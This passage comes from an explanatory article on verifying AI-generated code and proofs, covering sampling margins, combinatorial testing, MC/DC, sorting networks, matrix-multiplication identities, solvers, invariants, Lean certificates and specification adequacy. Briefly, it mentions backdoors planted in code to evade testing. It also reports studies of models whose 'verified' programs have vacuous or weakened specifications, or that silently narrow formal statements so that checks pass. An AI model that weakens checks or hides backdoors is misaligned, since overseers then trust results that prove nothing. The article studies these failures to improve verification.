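On a flat floor, d is 2. If the starting positions are 0.1 metres apart and L is 3, the required margin is 3 × 0.1 × √2/2, or about 0.21 metres. A robot that clears the wall by at least that much when started from every grid position also clears it from every position in between. If it clears the wall by only 0.15 metres from one of them, the check is inconclusive, even though the robot may be safe. Halving the spacing lowers the required margin to about 0.11 metres and roughly quadruples the number of starting positions.

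*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) uses this condition to check contraction metrics proposed by a learning system. A contraction metric is a mathematical function that can prove that nearby paths of a physical system draw together. A separate checker tests the necessary inequality on a grid, with the margin included. If the proposed metric satisfies the inequality everywhere with room to spare, a fine enough grid will confirm it. If that room shrinks to zero somewhere, the argument may not yield a fine enough grid. Preciado also rounds the arithmetic in the direction that makes a pass harder, because small numerical errors could otherwise use up the margin.

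All of this depends on L, which Preciado calculates from the formulas instead of estimating from samples. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) explains why an upper limit on L is necessary, using the example of a quantity that rises and falls in a regular wave. Samples spaced too far apart can miss the wave entirely, and without that limit nobody can tell whether the spacing is too wide.

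Some quantities have no finite L. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies a simulated cart that stops instantly when it hits a wall. A tiny change in position decides whether the cart keeps its speed or loses all of it, so no value of L is large enough. An if-statement in a program can create the same kind of jump, and the checker has to treat the two sides separately. Even without jumps, a neural network's output can change very steeply. Galois gives the example of an image classifier that mistakes a dog for an ostrich after a change too small for a person to see. With an L that large, the required margin may be impossible to meet on any grid small enough to check.

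The number of inputs is the other obstacle. Five inputs at 100 values each make 100⁵, or ten billion, grid points. Checking them all takes ten seconds at a billion checks a second, but 317 years if each point needs a one-second simulation. Even this grid is fairly coarse. If each input runs from 0 to 1, the spacing is about 0.01 and the required margin is about 0.011 × L. Halving that margin takes roughly 32 times as many points. Ten inputs at 100 values each would make 10²⁰ points.

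Random sampling does not avoid this growth. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) combines random samples with a Lipschitz constant to bound how badly a controller can violate a safety condition anywhere in a region. With N samples in d dimensions, the error in the bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/(d+2)). Halving the error in five dimensions therefore takes 2⁷ = 128 times as many samples.

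A successful grid check doesn't cover points outside the range. If L is too low, the check may also miss failures inside the range.

### Combinations of t parameters

Software with many settings has too many combinations to try, even when each setting has only a few values. Twenty on/off settings have 1,048,576 combinations. In t-way testing, for any t settings, each combination of their values appears in at least one test. With t = 2, eight well-chosen tests are enough for the twenty settings.

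NIST, the US standards institute, reports on its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* page that studies between 1999 and 2004 found that most failures depended on only one or two parameters. A two-parameter failure might appear only when an altitude is 0 and a volume is below 2.2. NIST reasons that if no failure depends on more than t parameters, testing all t-way combinations is in some sense equivalent to exhaustive testing. It describes 4-way to 6-way testing as "effectively exhaustive" but acknowledges that such tests are not guaranteed to find every defect.

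Nobody can know in advance that a new program satisfies the condition on t. An older NIST page reports that the largest number of parameters involved in a failure ranged from four to six across six studies, and describes the data as "certainly not conclusive". In one of the six, researchers had planted the faults themselves. The studies predate AI-written code, so they provide no direct evidence about it. A deliberately planted backdoor could require ten conditions to hold at once.

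A tutorial from SBA Research (2019) lists the choice of values as another gap, alongside timing and more complex interactions. The sensor function has a single parameter, so 1-way testing would be exhaustive if it tried all four billion values. In practice, testers choose a few values to represent the rest, and they find the fault only if they include −2³¹.

Aviation uses modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), another measure that people sometimes mistake for completeness. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains how it applies to the most critical class of airborne software. A decision is an expression such as "A or B", made up of conditions that are each true or false. The tests must show that each condition can independently change the decision's outcome. For "A or B", three tests are enough: only A true,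 only B true, and neither true.

A decision with n inputs generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues give an exercise with 36 inputs and 100 tests a second. Testing every combination would take nearly 22 years, while the minimum of 37 tests for MC/DC would take less than half a second. Real avionics code has contained expressions with 36 or more conditions.

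Full MC/DC coverage can miss simple faults. The sensor function makes one decision, whether the reading is negative. Tests with readings of −5 and 5 achieve 100% coverage, and the function passes both. Testing every combination of conditions would add no new tests, because the decision has only one condition. That condition is true for about two billion readings, and the tests try only one of them. MC/DC also cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot, because there is no code to measure. Aviation guidance therefore calls for tests based on the requirements, and engineers use MC/DC to find code that those tests did not exercise properly.

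### Conditions nobody listed

A check can cover its whole domain while the system still fails under a condition outside it. Galois gives the example of modeling how the human body regulates glucose, using data from insulin pumps and glucose monitors. Testers who covered the full range of both measurements could still miss conditions that matter to the patient, because meals, exercise and hormones also affect how the body responds, and the model does not receive any of them as a separate input.

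Aguilar Martín measured the effect of such an omission. A language model wrote a simulator of the cart from recorded runs, and the test accepted the simulator if it reproduced the recordings. Whenever the recordings contained no contact with the wall, the test accepted a simulator that had no wall. A planner that relied on it drove the cart against the wall and kept it there. With the wall at the farthest position tested, a random run had a 0.0024 probability of touching it, so forty random runs would all miss it about 91% of the time.

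The acceptance test also covered the wrong places. Only about 2% of the planner's queries to its simulator fell in the region where the test was certain to detect an error as large as the missing wall. The planner searched for high rewards, and the largest reward lay beyond the wall, where random runs seldom went.

More data helped in the simplest cases. When the recordings included a contact with the cart's wall or a similar stop on a pendulum, GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. With a two-dimensional obstacle, none of 156 attempts recovered the rule, even though the recordings included contacts. If the truth model had also lacked the wall, as the nine-mode model of the NASA truss lacked the 7-hertz vibration, an exhaustive comparison would not have helped.

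A running system can detect that a reading has left the range covered by the check and switch to a backup, but it cannot do this for a quantity that nobody thought to measure.

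## How can a check cover inputs too numerous to run?

Running every input in the domain stops being practical somewhere between 32 and 64 bits. Beyond that, a checker has to cover many inputs at once, as the grid check did for continuous ranges. Few programs come with the limit on the rate of change that the grid check needs, but many have other structure a checker can use.

### Theorems that shrink the domain

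A sorting network is a list of compare-and-swap steps that stays the same whatever the input values are. Each step compares the values in two positions and puts the smaller in the earlier position and the larger in the later one. Sixteen different values can arrive in 16! orders, or about 21 trillion.

By the 0-1 principle, a sorting network that correctly sorts every input made up only of zeros and ones also correctly sorts every other input. A check of a 16-position network therefore needs to run only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 inputs.

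To prove this, suppose a network fails on some input, so that a larger value u comes out ahead of a smaller value v. We run the network again on the same input, with every value greater than v replaced by 1 and every other value replaced by 0. The replacement never reverses the order of two values, so at every step each position holds the bit for the value it held in the original run. The output therefore has a 1 where u was, ahead of a 0 where v was. Any network that fails on some input thus also fails on an input of zeros and ones.

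Suppose a network for three values compares positions 1 and 2, then positions 2 and 3. It turns the input 3, 2, 1 into 2, 3, 1 and then 2, 1, 3, which is wrong because 2 is ahead of 1. Here v is 1, so values above 1 become 1 and the rest become 0. The matching binary input is therefore 1, 1, 0, which the network turns into 1, 0, 1. Comparing positions 1 and 2 again at the end fixes the network. Running the fixed network on all eight binary inputs is then enough to establish that it sorts any three numbers, names or dates.

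For 16 values the theorem is only a convenience, since a computer that makes a billion checks a second could test all 21 trillion orders in about six hours. For 32 values it cuts the time from 8 × 10¹⁸ years to 4 seconds. Few of the remaining binary inputs can be skipped, because for each one that is not already in order, there is a network that fails on that input alone. If the run stops early, any input it did not reach could be the one that fails.

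The theorem also applies only to networks. A program that behaves like a correct network except when one of the values is 48,611 would pass all 65,536 tests. So the checker must first confirm that the artefact consists only of compare-and-swap steps.

AlphaDev, a system that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, produced short assembly-language routines for sorting three, four or five items, and some of them went into a widely used C++ library. During its search, AlphaDev checked each candidate by running it on test sequences and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. For routines this small, a complete set of tests is also small. If a routine only moves its inputs and compares them with one another, without doing arithmetic on them or comparing them with constants, its behaviour depends only on their order, including ties. Three items have 13 possible orders, four have 75 and five have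 541, and a routine that sorts every one of these orders correctly is correct for all values. Tests using only zeros and ones would not have been enough, because an assembly routine, unlike a sorting network, can move one value after comparing two others.

Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes a similar approach in theoretical computer science. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, finds a finite construction, a program verifies it, and a separate argument "lifts" the result to a universal statement.

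### Replacing inputs with an algebraic identity

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, where the inputs are grids of numbers and there are infinitely many of them. The usual method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, which Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out in full. For matrices A and B, the top right entry of the answer should be a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen's method gets it by adding two of its seven products:

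a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

Multiplying out the brackets gives a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, which leaves the right answer, a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The cancellation works whatever numbers the letters stand for, so there is no need to test specific numbers.

A program can do this for a whole scheme by collecting coefficients. With 4 × 4 matrices there are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to pair an entry of A with an entry of B, and each pair has a coefficient in each of the 16 output entries. That makes 4,096 coefficients, and the scheme is right exactly when each of them is what it should be:

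Σₛ Lₛ(i, j) · Rₛ(k, l) · Pₛ(m, n) = 1 if j = k, i = m and l = n, and 0 otherwise

The sum runs over the multiplications in the scheme. L and R hold the weights that multiplication s applies to the entries of A and B, and P holds the weights applied to its result in the answer. These are the Brent equations. For a 48-multiplication scheme, checking them all takes fewer than 400,000 multiplications, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. If an equation fails, it gives a counterexample in which A is zero except for a 1 at position (i, j), B is zero except for a 1 at (k, l), and the scheme returns the wrong value at (m, n).

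Finding a scheme is much harder than checking one. *New ways to multiply 3 x 3-matrices* (2019) counts 621 unknowns in 729 equations for 3 × 3 matrices and 23 multiplications, and notes that a given scheme is easy to check but that it is not obvious how to construct one. This makes the problem a good fit for an AI system that is often wrong, since its errors are easy to catch.

Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports a scheme with 48 for matrices of complex numbers. In the AlphaEvolve system, language models repeatedly rewrite a program, automatic evaluators score each version, and the better versions are used in the next round. Here the program was a numerical search for schemes. Its results were only approximate, so the evaluation rounded every entry to the nearest integer or half-integer, which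 allowed the scheme to be confirmed exactly. One of the language models' additions to the search, a "hallucination loss", replaces some values at random, which does no harm in a search but would be alarming in a checker.

The claim still has to state which kinds of entries it covers. cp4space (2022), a mathematics blog, describes an older method by Winograd that also uses 48 multiplications, but it works only if ab always equals ba. Mathematicians want schemes that also work when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix, where the order of multiplication matters. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, found a scheme with 47 multiplications, but it is right only in arithmetic modulo 2, where a leftover coefficient of 2 counts as 0. Novikov and colleagues call theirs the first scheme of rank 48 for complex matrices, although Dumas and colleagues mention that a similar result had already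 appeared.

In 2025 Dumas and colleagues converted AlphaEvolve's scheme into one that uses only rational numbers, so that it works in any number system that contains one half. Nobody seems to have got below 48 multiplications in those systems since. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists 47 as an unsolved problem, and a University of Lille catalogue lists the rational 48-multiplication scheme as matching the best known. More recently, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of additions, subtractions and scalings from 315 to 204.

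A coefficient check always finishes. The nearest thing to an inconclusive result is a scheme whose equations hold to nine decimal places, which does not show whether they hold exactly. Epoch AI requires exact fractions and rejects even "0.5". A failed search for a scheme with 47 multiplications does not prove that none exists, and Epoch AI considers it unlikely that 48 is the best possible.

An exact identity doesn't cover rounding errors either. Computers usually multiply matrices in floating-point arithmetic, and two schemes that satisfy the same 4,096 equations can accumulate errors at different rates. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) found a variant whose error bound, in one common measure, grows with matrix size n as n^2.335, compared with n^2.628 for their earlier version. For matrices with a thousand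 rows, the earlier bound is about 7.6 times as large, ignoring constant factors. Someone who cares about accuracy has to write a tolerance into R and check that as well.

### Asking a solver for a disagreement

Most programs are neither sorting networks nor matrix formulas, so checking them requires a more general method. For a program without loops, the usual method is to combine the program with its truth model and use a solver to search for an input on which they differ.

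For the sensor function, the checker represents the reading as 32 unknown bits. It translates the function into a formula over those bits, does the same for the truth model T(x) = min(|x|, 2³¹ − 1), and adds the condition S(x) ≠ T(x). A SAT solver, which decides whether any choice of bits makes a formula true, can then take over. (An SMT solver accepts the question in terms of numbers and often does the translation into bits itself.)

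The solver doesn't need to try four billion readings. If it sets the sign bit to 0, the reading is not negative, so both formulas return it unchanged and the outputs can't differ. That disposes of two billion readings in one step. With the sign bit set to 1, both sides negate the reading and still agree, unless the true magnitude is above the cap. Solvers work at a lower level than this, guessing one bit at a time and working out what follows. When a set of guesses leads to a contradiction, the solver records which of them caused it and never tries that combination again. In this case it ends with an answer:

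x = −2,147,483,648, S(x) = −2,147,483,648, T(x) = 2,147,483,647

The engineer can run the function on this reading and see the fault, so nobody has to trust the solver.

Now suppose that the new sensor delivers 64-bit readings, and the AI system has rewritten the function. It returns 2⁶³ − 1 for a reading of −2⁶³, the negated reading for any other negative number, and the reading itself otherwise. The truth model has the same form, with 2⁶³ − 1 as its cap. Running every input would take centuries. The solver instead reports that no input satisfies S(x) ≠ T(x), so the function is right for every reading.

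The whole domain splits into three cases, each simple enough to check by hand. For x = −2⁶³, the true magnitude is 2⁶³, so the cap applies and both sides give 2⁶³ − 1. For any other negative reading, −x is at most 2⁶³ − 1, so it fits in 64 bits and the cap changes nothing. For zero and positive readings, both sides give x.

This depends on how the engineer wrote the truth model. The magnitude of −2⁶³ doesn't fit in a signed 64-bit number, so T has to use at least 65 bits. In the 32-bit version, a truth model written in 32-bit arithmetic would wrap around just as the faulty function does. Both would give −2,147,483,648 for the lowest reading, and the solver would prove that they agree on every input.

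A solver may also return "unknown" or run out of time. Neither outcome is evidence for or against correctness, however long the solver has run, because a failing input may be among those it has not ruled out. The time a solver needs depends more on the structure of the question than on the number of inputs. Multiplication is notoriously difficult, and a solver may fail to prove in any reasonable time that two correct 64-bit multiplier circuits agree. When the result is inconclusive, the cautious response is to treat the artefact as unverified and ask the generator for a version that is easier to compare.

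Hardware engineers have long used this kind of equivalence checking on circuits. It also suits AI-written optimisations, where the old version can serve as the truth model. For example, Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found a "functionally equivalent" simplification in the circuit design of Google's AI accelerators. An equivalence check decides whether two designs are functionally equivalent in this way.

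### Unrolling loops up to a bound

Loops complicate this, because the number of steps depends on the input and a formula has a fixed length. Suppose an AI system has written this function to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
i = 0
s = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    s = s + i
return s
```

The truth model is n(n + 1)/2. Bounded model checking replaces the loop with k copies of its body, each of which runs only if i is still less than n. The program then has no loop, so a solver can compare it with the truth model as before. With k = 3, the function returns 0, 1, 3 and 6 for n from 0 to 3, and the solver finds no disagreement.

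For n = 4 the original program would run the loop a fourth time, which the unrolled version can't do. Some checks ignore such inputs, so a pass shows only that no error occurs within three rounds. A better check also uses the solver to find out whether any permitted input needs another round. If none does, the bounded check covers the whole domain. For instance, if n comes from an 8-bit field, it is never more than 255, so unrolling the loop 255 times is enough. If n can be any 32-bit number, the solver returns n = 4 as an input that the check with k = 3 has missed.

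Suppose s is a 32-bit signed integer. After 65,535 rounds it holds 2,147,450,880, which still fits. The next round adds 65,536, and the total exceeds the largest possible value by 32,769. A check with any k up to 65,535 finds nothing wrong. The checker can find the overflow only when k reaches 65,536, and by then the formula contains 65,536 copies of the loop body and the solver may run out of time or memory. If the solver finishes with k = 400 but times out with k = 500, the engineer has a result for only the first 400 rounds.

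Bounded model checking is still useful for finding bugs, because many appear within a few loop iterations. In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) credit it with finding numerical errors and memory-safety problems that ordinary testing often misses. They also cite 2024 work in which language models wrote loop invariants so that the checker could avoid unrolling the loops.

### Proving loops of any length with an invariant

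An invariant makes it possible to prove something about a loop without knowing how often it runs. For the summing function, the precondition is that n is a whole number and n ≥ 0. The postcondition is that the returned s equals n(n + 1)/2. Leave the limits of 32-bit arithmetic aside for a moment, and take this invariant:

s = i(i + 1)/2 and 0 ≤ i ≤ n

The proof has three parts.

- Initialization: before the first round, i and s are both 0. The formula gives 0, and 0 ≤ n by the precondition, so the invariant holds.
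- Preservation: suppose the invariant holds and the loop goes round again, so i < n. The new value of i is i + 1, which is at most n. The new value of s is i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1), which equals (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. This is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i, so the invariant still holds.
- Exit: when the loop stops, i is no longer less than n. The invariant says i ≤ n, so i = n and s = n(n + 1)/2, as the postcondition requires.

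The loop must also stop, which it does because n − i is never negative and falls by one each round. The proof covers every n. For 32-bit arithmetic, the engineer can add n ≤ 65,535 to the precondition. The invariant then implies that s never exceeds 2,147,450,880, which fits in 32 bits.

With that limit, n has only 65,536 possible values, and it would be easier to run them all. But the same three steps work for a loop that adds up an array of readings, where the invariant is that s equals the sum of the first i readings. An array of 100 readings has 2³²⁰⁰ possible contents, but the proof doesn't get any longer.

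Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, automates this kind of reasoning. The programmer writes the precondition, postcondition and invariants, and Dafny turns them into queries for an SMT solver called Z3. Finding the right invariant is usually the difficult part. Without i ≤ n, the invariant is too weak for the summing proof, which fails at the last step even though the function is correct. The solver has to allow for states that no run of the program reaches, such as n = 3, i = 5 and s = 15.

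In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to write invariants and proofs for 37 algorithms. People approved the specifications and supervised the work. Their tools test each proposed invariant before attempting a proof. One test takes a state from a real run, alters it so that the invariant still holds, and then executes the loop body. If the invariant no longer holds afterwards, it is too weak, even though it may hold in every real run.

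Wesselink and colleagues also explain that a proof may fail or time out because the statement is false, the invariant is too weak, the proof is missing a fact, or the solver has too much information to process. In their proof of the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, which analyses the paths through a graph, an incomplete attempt to hide definitions from the solver left 36 timeouts in the main method. Hiding them consistently, and revealing each one only where a proof needed it, removed all 36. Elsewhere in the work, they searched for counterexamples to seven statements that still failed after every such technique, and found that all seven were false. A single timeout is therefore weak evidence of a fault, but a failure that persists after repeated restructuring deserves suspicion.

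### Abstract interpretation and false alarms

People and language models have to invent invariants, but a program can calculate simple ones. Abstract interpretation does this by running the code on descriptions of sets of values. The simplest description is an interval, such as "between 0 and 100". Each operation produces an interval wide enough to include every result that could occur.

For the original sensor function, the analysis starts with the interval of all possible readings, from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1. In the branch for negative readings, the interval shrinks to −2³¹ to −1. Negating it gives 1 to 2³¹, and since 2³¹ doesn't fit in a signed 32-bit integer, the analyser warns of a possible overflow. The warning is correct, and the analyser produces it without running the function on any reading.

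Interval analysis can raise a false alarm on the summing loop. Suppose the precondition limits n to 100, so that s never exceeds 5,050. The analyser's interval for s grows from 0–1 to 0–3 and then further as the loop repeats. To make sure the analysis finishes, many analysers replace a growing interval with a much wider one, in this case "0 or more". They then warn that s may overflow, although it can't. Because the intervals for i and s are separate, the analysis has lost the connection between them that the invariant s = i(i + 1)/2 expressed. More elaborate methods keep track of such connections but need more time and memory.

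If a sound analyser gives no warning about overflow, the program has no overflow on any permitted input. A warning only means that the analyser could not rule out an overflow. Somebody then has to find an input that causes one, or use a more precise method to show that no such input exists. The analysis usually checks for general faults such as overflow and division by zero, so a clean result seldom shows that the program returns the right answer. Similar methods can bound the motion of physical systems.

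### Certificates: checking the proof separately

When a solver returns a disagreement, anyone can confirm it by running the program. A report that no disagreement exists is harder to confirm, because solvers are large, intricately optimised programs and a bug could make one abandon part of the search too soon. Many solvers can therefore write out a certificate, a proof that a much smaller program can check.

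A very small case has two unknowns, a and b, and four conditions:

- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or b
- not a or not b

The conditions "a or b" and "a or not b" together imply that a is true, whichever value b has. In the same way, "not a or b" and "not a or not b" imply that a is false, so no choice of values can satisfy all four conditions. The certificate consists of the lines "a", "not a" and "contradiction", each listing the earlier lines it follows from. A program can check the certificate by confirming each step, however the solver found those steps and even if the solver's code has a bug. Real certificates can run to millions of lines, but the program that checks them can still be short.

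If a step is wrong, the small program rejects the certificate. The claim may still be true, so the search resumes and the rejection doesn't count as a counterexample.

Proof assistants extend this to ordinary mathematics. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, a small component called the kernel checks every step of every proof. For example, *51 Additions per Recursive Step for Rank-23 3×3 Matrix Multiplication* (2026) presents a scheme for multiplying 3 × 3 matrices and a Lean proof that it is correct over any ring. The whole file takes less than ten seconds to check.

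Proving that no better scheme exists is a much larger task. In arithmetic modulo 2, every coefficient is 0 or 1, so a scheme with 22 multiplications for 3 × 3 matrices has 594 bits, and there are about 10¹⁷⁹ candidates. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) proves that none of them works. Search programs divided the problem into batches and spread them over many machines, but the proof doesn't rely on those programs. The Lean check fails if a batch contains an error or is missing, which matters because a large search can easily skip a case unnoticed. For the integers, *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers* (2026) proves that at least 22 multiplications are necessary, so the minimum there is 22 or 23.

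This separation between search and checking is why an AI system can write the proof as well as the code, since the author of a proof need not be trustworthy either. *A Structural Proof of the Lower Bound 21 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication* (2026) points out that nobody needs access to a language model to check its proof. The checking can also be far quicker than the writing. The largest of the proofs by Wesselink and colleagues, for an algorithm that tests how well connected a graph is, has 9,731 lines of Dafny. It took 14 days from specification to first successful verification, and a desktop computer re-verifies it in under four minutes. (Dafny relies on Z3 for this, so the trusted program is a good deal larger than Lean's kernel.)

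A person still has to read the statement that the proof establishes. *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers* gives an auditor four tasks:

1. Read the definitions and the theorems.
2. Build the project, so that Lean checks every proof.
3. Confirm that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.
4. Replay the build with an independent kernel checker.

A machine can do nearly all of this except the reading. The auditor never has to read the proofs, which helps when an AI system has written thousands of lines of them.

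Large calculations can be too slow for Lean's kernel. *An independent proof of the even-dimensional S-matrix inequality* (2026) uses a common compromise. The kernel checks a proof that a checking program is sound, and the computer then runs a compiled version of that program. This is faster, but users have to trust Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. The paper's proof also assumes a lemma from an earlier publication, not yet formalised, so its conclusion depends on that lemma being right.

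None of this guarantees that an AI system will find a proof. Dantas and colleagues model the process as four stages, from writing the code to satisfying the solver, and assume that every attempt at a stage has the same probability δ of success. The expected number of attempts is then 4/δ, or eight if δ is one half. They report more than 90,000 trials that closely match this formula, but the trials were simulations of the same model, so they provide little evidence about whether real language models behave this way. If a language model keeps making the same mistake, its attempts are not independent. And if the code violates its specification, no valid proof exists, so the system can keep trying until it changes the code or someone stops it.

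## How do we know the truth model is right?

An exhaustive check shows whether the artefact matches the truth model, but not whether the truth model matches what people wanted. Suppose the specification for a sorting function requires ascending order but does not require the output to contain the same items as the input. A function that always returns an empty list then passes for every input. Judging an output requires a reliable way to tell which outputs are right, and software testers call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem.

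Two conditions make the new question more exact. Let A* describe the inputs that will really arrive, and R* the outputs that the users would accept. The checker works with written versions, A and R. A pass against the written versions carries over to the users' needs if, for every input x and output y,

A*(x) ⇒ A(x)

A*(x) and R(x, y) ⇒ R*(x, y)

The first line requires that the written assumptions allow every input that arrives. The second requires that every output allowed by the written relation be acceptable. No program can confirm either line, because A* and R* exist only in people's heads. Writing them down produces another A and R, which may also be wrong.

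Mistakes that make R too strict usually get noticed, because correct work fails the check. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a rule that writing data to JSON, a common text format, and reading it back returns the original data. This rule fails in Python, although it sounds obviously true, because a table with the number 1 as a key comes back with the text "1" as the key. A checker would soon find a counterexample, and somebody could then decide whether to change the code or the rule. If R is too loose, incorrect work can pass the check, and nobody has a reason to look for the mistake.

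### Where truth models come from

When existing code serves as the truth model, checking it against a second source, such as its documentation, can reveal some of the bugs that would otherwise become part of the standard. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that reads Python modules, infers general properties from the code and its documentation, and searches for inputs that violate them. A property inferred from the code alone may only describe what the code does, but if the code contradicts its documentation, at least one of them is wrong.

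A published standard has the advantage that the programmer did not write it, but it may leave cases open, as the C standard does for integer overflow, and the program may follow a different design. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of etcd, a database that uses a published method called Raft to keep copies of its data on several machines. Claude returned essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper. This specification passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored near 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real program.

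People who write a specification from scratch have to make choices that the proof tool can't make. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue shared by several parts of a program. Someone must first decide whether to prove memory safety or the order in which items leave, since a valid proof of the wrong property is no help. They must also decide whether memory can run out and which operations happen in a single step. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has a proof that about 8,700 lines of C do exactly what their specification requires, and Tolmach and Klaus say the specification took years of expert work.

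AI makes specifications much easier to draft, but its mistakes are easy to overlook. In FaithformBench, a 2026 test of models that translate mathematics into formal statements, researchers supplied the deliberately false step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). One model, Kimina, translated it into Lean and declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption excludes every input, and Lean will accept a proof of the false statement. According to Tolmach and Klaus, every specially trained translator in the test made silent changes of this kind, and the problem was worst in those best at translating true statements.

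### Proofs with little to prove

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, examined what "verified" means for programs that a language model writes in Dafny, the language with a built-in verifier. They separate three questions, which they call surfaces:

- Surface A: did the verifier accept the program?
- Surface B: does the program's postcondition refer to a condition defined in the separate specification?
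- Surface C: does that condition capture what the user asked for?

Their example is a function that should return the maximum of a list. The specification file defines a condition called MaxCorrect. In one version, the condition is strong, but the function has no postcondition, so Dafny never has to prove MaxCorrect and accepts the program. In another version, the postcondition names MaxCorrect, but MaxCorrect only requires the result to be zero or more. Given the list 5, 3, 7, the function returns 0 and still satisfies its specification. An adequate condition would require that the result be in the list and that no item be larger.

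To see how often the reference to a specification is missing, Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a 2025 method for writing Python programs by way of Dafny. They ran it ten times on each task in three sets of short programming tasks. The last two rows of the table are shares of the programs that the verifier accepted.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
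| Verifier accepted the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Program has any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Postcondition refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The likely reason is the example in the prompt, which shows the model a function with no postcondition, followed by some test cases. Dafny assumes during verification that those tests pass, and checks them only when the program runs. When Dafny accepts a program, it has therefore proved that the program terminates and performs no undefined operation, but not that it returns the right answer. Most of the programs seem to have been right anyway, since 92.6% of all attempts on HumanEval passed that benchmark's own tests.

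The 1.9% figure needs some care because, as Vempaty and colleagues point out, a missing reference does not prove that a specification is empty. A function that doubles a number may have the postcondition "the result equals 2x", which is complete but refers to nothing in the specification file. Conversely, a condition that is always true would count as a reference if it had a name. The row above gives stronger evidence. On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all, so for them Dafny had no statement about the right answer to prove.

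Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, which rejects any proof that doesn't refer to the specification. VCG writes and verifies programs in Dafny, then translates them into Rust. Among fully verified programs, 124 of 1,080 (11.48%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed them on a set of programming-contest problems. A weak specification is the most obvious explanation, but a faulty translation into Rust or an error in the hidden tests could also cause these failures, and the totals do not separate the causes. All of these results come from one model.

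### When the same model writes the specification and the code

A user without formal training would probably give the AI system a request in ordinary language and leave the rest to it. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on 400 tasks, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. The model writes a specification, then a program to satisfy it, and a verifier checks the program against the specification. The model can't change the specification afterward, so it can't make a failed proof succeed by dropping a condition.

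People wrote a hidden list of obligations for each task. For each obligation about the output, a solver tested whether the model's specification implied it. For each assumption about the input, the solver tested the reverse, whether the listed assumption implied the model's, so a model earned no credit for excluding awkward inputs. These are the same two conditions as before, with the hand-written list replacing A* and R*.

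An average of 71.0% of programs passed the verifier across four models and the four languages, but only 44.1% both passed and had a specification that covered every obligation. In one Python task, the function had to return x if a flag was true and y if it was false. The model's first specification covered only the true case, so a function that always returned x would have satisfied it.

On Rust, the verifier accepted 91 of 100 programs by Kimi-K2.7-Code, a Chinese coding model, but only 57 of those 91 had a complete specification. When the researchers supplied complete specifications, the model again produced 91 verified programs, so the pass rate did not show that many of its own specifications were incomplete. The two sets of 91 tasks were not identical. On two tasks, the model failed to prove that a multiplication could not overflow, which the supplied specifications required but its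 own had not.

Letting a model retry with the verifier's error messages helped its programs pass but did much less to make the specifications complete. With retries, the number of verified C programs from DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 34 to 60, while the number that also had complete specifications rose only from 8 to 11. Asking models to list the requirements before formalising them raised average coverage from 72% to 78%. But the fuller specifications were often harder to prove, and Kimi's verified Rust programs fell from 91 to 60. Using both techniques raised the overall success rate from 44.1% to 49.1%.

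These figures may overstate how often the specifications were inadequate. In one Rust task, the model's single equation about a shortened list covered two of three obligations. Splitting it into separate statements about length and contents covered all three, which suggests that the wording affected the score. Qian and colleagues also had to decide for themselves what counted as correct before they could score the models. Their hand-written lists settled some details that the requests had left open, so a model could lose credit for a different but reasonable reading.

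### Rules that nobody wrote down

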